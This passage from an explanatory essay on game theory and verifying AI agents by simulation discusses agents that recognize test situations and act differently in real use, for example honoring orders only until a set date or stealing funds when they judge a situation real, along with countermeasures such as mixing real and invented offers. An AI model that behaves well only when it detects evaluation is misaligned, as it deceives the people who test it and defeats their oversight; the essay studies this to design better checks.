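The examiner needs the model and the recorded inputs, which the retailer wants to keep from the supplier, so a neutral examiner or an enclave could do the replay. Zhou also built a zero-knowledge proof that two hidden texts match closely enough. It takes about 0.2 seconds for a text of 1,024 characters. The proof doesn't show where the second text came from, so the supplier has to trust whoever reran the model.

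### Agents that recognize a simulation

Even when the policy examined is provably the policy that acts, it can behave differently in a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized official emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during those tests. The same software ran in the laboratory and on the road, so comparing hashes would not have revealed the difference in behavior.

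A purchasing agent may have many clues that it is being tested. The supplier's invented offers may mention order numbers that don't exist, or arrive by the hundred in one afternoon. The simplest way to pass the test and act differently later is a rule to honor every order until a certain date. An auditor could find that rule in ordinary code, but perhaps not if the retailer had trained it into the model's weights.

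If the agent sometimes fails to recognize a simulation, running more simulations helps. Suppose Bobble's assistant recognizes each simulation with probability *s* and steals whenever it believes the situation is real. Alice runs *n* simulations and walks away if she sees a theft. The assistant passes all *n* simulations with probability *s*ⁿ, so cheating earns Bobble $150,000 × *s*ⁿ on average, compared with $25,000 for honesty. Alice needs 18 simulations to make cheating less profitable than honesty if *s* = 0.9, and 179 if *s* = 0.99. If the assistant always recognizes a simulation, running more of them does not help. The calculation assumes that the assistant's mistakes are independent, but a single clue, such as the date, could reveal all the simulations.

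Alice can make it harder for the assistant to recognize a test by using recorded real situations and by controlling the clock and network connection it sees. The coffee supplier could also mix one real offer with 299 invented ones and hold the retailer to the agent's answer to the real one. An agent that can't tell which offer is real can't treat it differently from the others. But this works only for decisions that the agent makes on the spot, and whether it cancels in October may depend on an offer that nobody has made yet.

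### Randomness that a simulator can't predict

An agent can also act differently from its simulation by chance. In the original analysis of Alice and Bobble, simulation revealed even the outcomes of the assistant's random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) assumes instead that the simulator learns only the probabilities. This is more realistic, since software can draw random numbers from an unpredictable physical source.

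In the paper's main example, Bob's software agent asks Alice for $100,000 to invest. If the agent is honest, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it steals the money, Alice loses $100,000 and Bob gains $100,000. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the agent before deciding.

Suppose Bob submits an agent that is always honest. He would do better with one that is honest 99% of the time, because Alice would see the odds and still expect a profit. He can continue in this way. If the agent is honest with probability *p*, Alice expects

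20,000*p* − 100,000(1 − *p*)

dollars from trusting it, which is positive as long as *p* is above 5/6, or about 83.3%. Her $2,000 fee doesn't restrain Bob, because she has already spent it by the time she decides. But at 83.3% she gains nothing by trusting the agent, so she has no reason to pay for a simulation. Without one, Bob's agent steals, so she keeps her money and both end up with nothing.

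Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides if the simulated player sees the other's move before acting. This result applies to the coffee supplier's case, because the retailer's agent decides whether to cancel after the supplier has granted the discount.

Simulation can help if Alice has a safer option that the agent can't distinguish from full trust. For example, she could secretly register her business in a place with higher taxes but more secure banks. She and Bob then each earn $10,000 if the agent is honest, and Bob gets only $25,000 of her money if it steals. Alice prefers this option if the agent is honest less than 88.2% of the time. Bob earns less when she chooses it, so he has a reason not to make the agent any less honest than that.

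In the resulting equilibrium, Bob submits the 88.2% agent 92% of the time and a pure thief 8% of the time. Alice simulates 31% of the time and otherwise chooses the safer option. On average, she gains about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. Kovařík and colleagues extend this result to a class of games with several levels of trust. They also find that simulation can help when players must both trust each other and agree on one of several joint projects. For games in general, they prove that deciding whether simulation helps is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method for doing it.

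Unpredictable randomness can also protect a secret that makes cooperation possible, such as the company founder's randomly chosen password. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games, learning the probabilities lets both players do better, but learning the exact outcome doesn't.

An enclave might let Alice predict the assistant's behavior without learning its secrets. Bobble could commit to a secret random seed, a number from which the assistant derives all its random choices. The enclave would simulate the assistant with that seed and report only whether it steals, so any password it generates would stay inside the enclave. The live assistant would have to use the same seed, so Alice would learn whether it will actually steal.

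Even with the same seed, a small change in a prompt can change a model's answer, so the live situation would have to match the simulated one exactly. In Zhou's tests, several models also gave varying answers to identical questions with random sampling turned off, so an owner that rents such a model can't promise exactly what it will do. A small program that blocks cancellations avoids this problem because it needs no randomness.
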